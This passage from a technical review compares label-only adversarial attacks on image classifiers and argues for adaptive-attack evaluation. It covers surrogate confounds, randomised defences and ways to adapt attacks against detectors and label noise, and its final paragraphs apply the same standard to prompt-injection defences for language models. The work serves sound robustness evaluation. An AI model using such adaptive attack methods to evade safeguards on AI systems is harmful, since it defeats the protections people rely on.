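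Both papers also report untargeted l2 attacks on defended models. Ma and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 networks defended by standard adversarial training and by TRADES, a variant that trades accuracy on clean images against robustness. Prior-OPT with two surrogates did best. Xu and colleagues attacked models defended by standard adversarial training and by MIMIR, which trains a network partly by having it reconstruct masked images. They report that their attacks did best against both defenses. The papers plot these results as curves and don't list the distances.

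In both papers, the surrogates on ImageNet were adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks. Ma and colleagues used versions trained against l-infinity changes of 4/255 or 8/255, or l2 changes of 3. In their tests, the surrogates therefore had the same architecture as the attacked model and similar training. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack used no surrogate. When Prior-OPT beats them, its lead comes from both a better estimator and rough knowledge of how the defender trained the model.

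The results on an undefended Swin Transformer show how large the second benefit can be. These are mean distances after 10,000 queries, compared with 9.90 for Sign-OPT:

| Attack | ResNet-50 surrogate | ConViT surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Prior-Sign-OPT | 9.25 | 7.62 |
| Prior-OPT | 9.63 | 5.56 |

Switching Prior-OPT's surrogate from ResNet-50 to ConViT, which is more similar to the target model, cut its distance by 42%. Replacing Prior-Sign-OPT with the more elaborate Prior-OPT estimator cut the distance by 27% with ConViT but increased it by 4% with ResNet-50. Neither paper has a table like this for defended models, where the surrogate's training could matter as much as its architecture does here.

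A few controls would separate the two benefits:

- Run Prior-OPT with a normally trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The change in distance shows what knowledge of the defence is worth.
- Run it with an adversarially trained surrogate of a different architecture, which shows how much depends on sharing the ResNet-50 design.
- Give the same surrogates to simpler attacks. For example, the hybrid baseline of Suya and colleagues would work with Sign-OPT in place of Square Attack.
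- Replace the prior with the surrogate's gradient for an unrelated image. The attack then pays the same query cost but gets almost no information about the image under attack, much like a placebo in a drug trial.

Suya and colleagues also recommend varying how much relevant data the attacker has and tracking how each attack's performance changes. For a defended model, an evaluator could start with a normally trained surrogate, then use one with weak adversarial training, and finish with one trained by the defender's method.

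Some existing comparisons have fewer confounds. Xu and colleagues gave PARS-OPT and Prior-OPT the same adversarially trained surrogate, so unequal knowledge can't explain any difference between the attacks. Their comparison still combines momentum with the change of step-size rule. The MIMIR test also gives the attacker less help than the test on standard adversarial training, because the surrogate wasn't trained with MIMIR.

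### Why a gain may not carry over to a defended model

An attack component can help on an undefended model and do little on a defended one, or the reverse. Each component exploits some property of the model, and a defence can change that property.

For the reasons given earlier, adversarial training should make a low-frequency subspace more useful and a normally trained surrogate less useful. Any gain from momentum could grow or shrink, because it depends on how unevenly the decision boundary curves, which adversarial training may change.

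Randomised defences could reverse the ranking of Prior-OPT and Prior-Sign-OPT. With one prior, Prior-OPT needs two binary searches per estimate, about 30 queries in total. If 1% of labels are wrong, about 26% of its estimates will include at least one wrong label, and an error early in a search can ruin the weight given to the prior. Prior-Sign-OPT makes one query per direction when estimating the gradient, so the same noise lowers its cosine by only about 2%. Like Prior-OPT, it still needs a binary search to find the ray distance, but fewer of its steps can be badly damaged by a single wrong label.

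A component's gain can also carry over to a defended model without showing up in the success rate. Suppose a component cuts every distance by 30%, and an attack succeeds if it gets within a distance of 3. The component then turns failures into successes only for images whose distance was between 3 and 4.3. An undefended model may have many such images. On an adversarially trained model, most distances may be above 5, so the success rate would hardly change even though the component still cuts every distance by 30%. Reporting distances alongside success rates makes the gain visible.

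### What a stronger attack reveals about a defence

A stronger attack finds closer adversarial examples, so it lowers a model's measured robustness. It may still rank defences incorrectly, because accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on true robustness, and the gap between the two can differ from one defence to another.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked two versions of ME-Net, a defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. They attacked both on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, by following approximate gradients that ignored the reconstruction. They then strengthened the attack by averaging each gradient over 40 random deletions.

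| Defence | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |

The same network with adversarial training alone kept over 40% accuracy. Adding ME-Net to adversarial training seemed to help under the original attack, but the combination was worse than adversarial training alone under the stronger attack, probably because the attack used during training had been too weak.

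Tramèr and colleagues then removed the deletion and reconstruction steps and attacked the ME-Net classifier on its own. They couldn't get its accuracy below 10%, which is surprising for a network without adversarial training. Most of the 15% accuracy that remained under the stronger attack therefore seems to come from training on damaged images, and little from the processing at test time. Ablating the defence instead of the attack, as they did here, can be more useful for someone deciding what to deploy.

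The tests of PARS-OPT can't rank standard adversarial training against MIMIR for a similar reason. The surrogate probably resembles the model trained with standard adversarial training more than the one trained with MIMIR, so it gives the attack a better prior against the former. MIMIR could look more robust simply because the attack started with a worse estimate of its gradients. To compare the defences, an evaluator would need to run the strongest available attack against each one, even if the attacks differ.

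#### Adapting a label-only attack to the defence

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is fully specified. The attacker knows how the defence works and is limited only by the threat model, which states what access the attacker has and what changes are allowed. If the defender modifies the defence, the attacker may adapt again.

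Testing defences with adaptive attacks is now standard, but it is often done badly. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had been tested with adaptive attacks in their original papers, and substantially reduced the claimed robustness of every one. Their attacks used no new techniques and were consistently simpler than the original ones.

They recommend using earlier attacks, including adaptive attacks designed for other defences, only as a "useful sanity check". They argue that for any fixed attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. This is easy for label-only attacks. A defender could return a random label whenever the top two scores are nearly equal, which would disrupt HopSkipJumpAttack's binary search and probes while leaving most adversarial examples in place.

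So running HopSkipJumpAttack or PARS-OPT with default settings is a sanity check, however good the attack is. Adapting one usually takes modest changes:

- If the model rejects suspicious inputs, count an attack as successful only when the classifier errs and the detector accepts the input. The attack then searches for the boundary of the whole system.
- For random labels, use a noise-tolerant search such as PopSkipJump's.
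- If the service rounds its inputs, increase the probe radius until the probes survive rounding.

Tramèr and colleagues sometimes used label-only attacks as part of an adaptive attack when a defence made the objective hard to differentiate. But they doubt that any automated tool can replace an attack designed by hand. AutoAttack, the leading automated suite at the time, was tested on four of the defences they studied and only partly succeeded against two that they broke completely.

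When several attacks have been run against a defence, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends measuring the defence by the best attack for each image instead of the best attack on average. If two attacks each succeed on 60% of images, either one alone leaves an accuracy of 40%. If their successes are independent, at least one succeeds on 84% of images, so the accuracy is no higher than 16%. Someone comparing the attacks with each other should keep their results separate.

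Work on language models has since adopted the same standard. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) accepts non-adaptive attacks as a baseline but warns that they often miss what a resourceful attacker would do. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the best approach against image classifiers was usually for a person to write attack code for the specific defence and let it run, whereas expert humans still often beat automated attacks against language models.

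*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) adds a reporting rule that would suit label-only attacks. All its results come from an adversary who knows the defence, and it names the one defence for which an adaptive attack was beyond its budget. Noise can raise the number of queries a label-only attack needs to a million per image. An evaluator who can't run that many should report that no properly adapted attack was run, and give the number of queries used.
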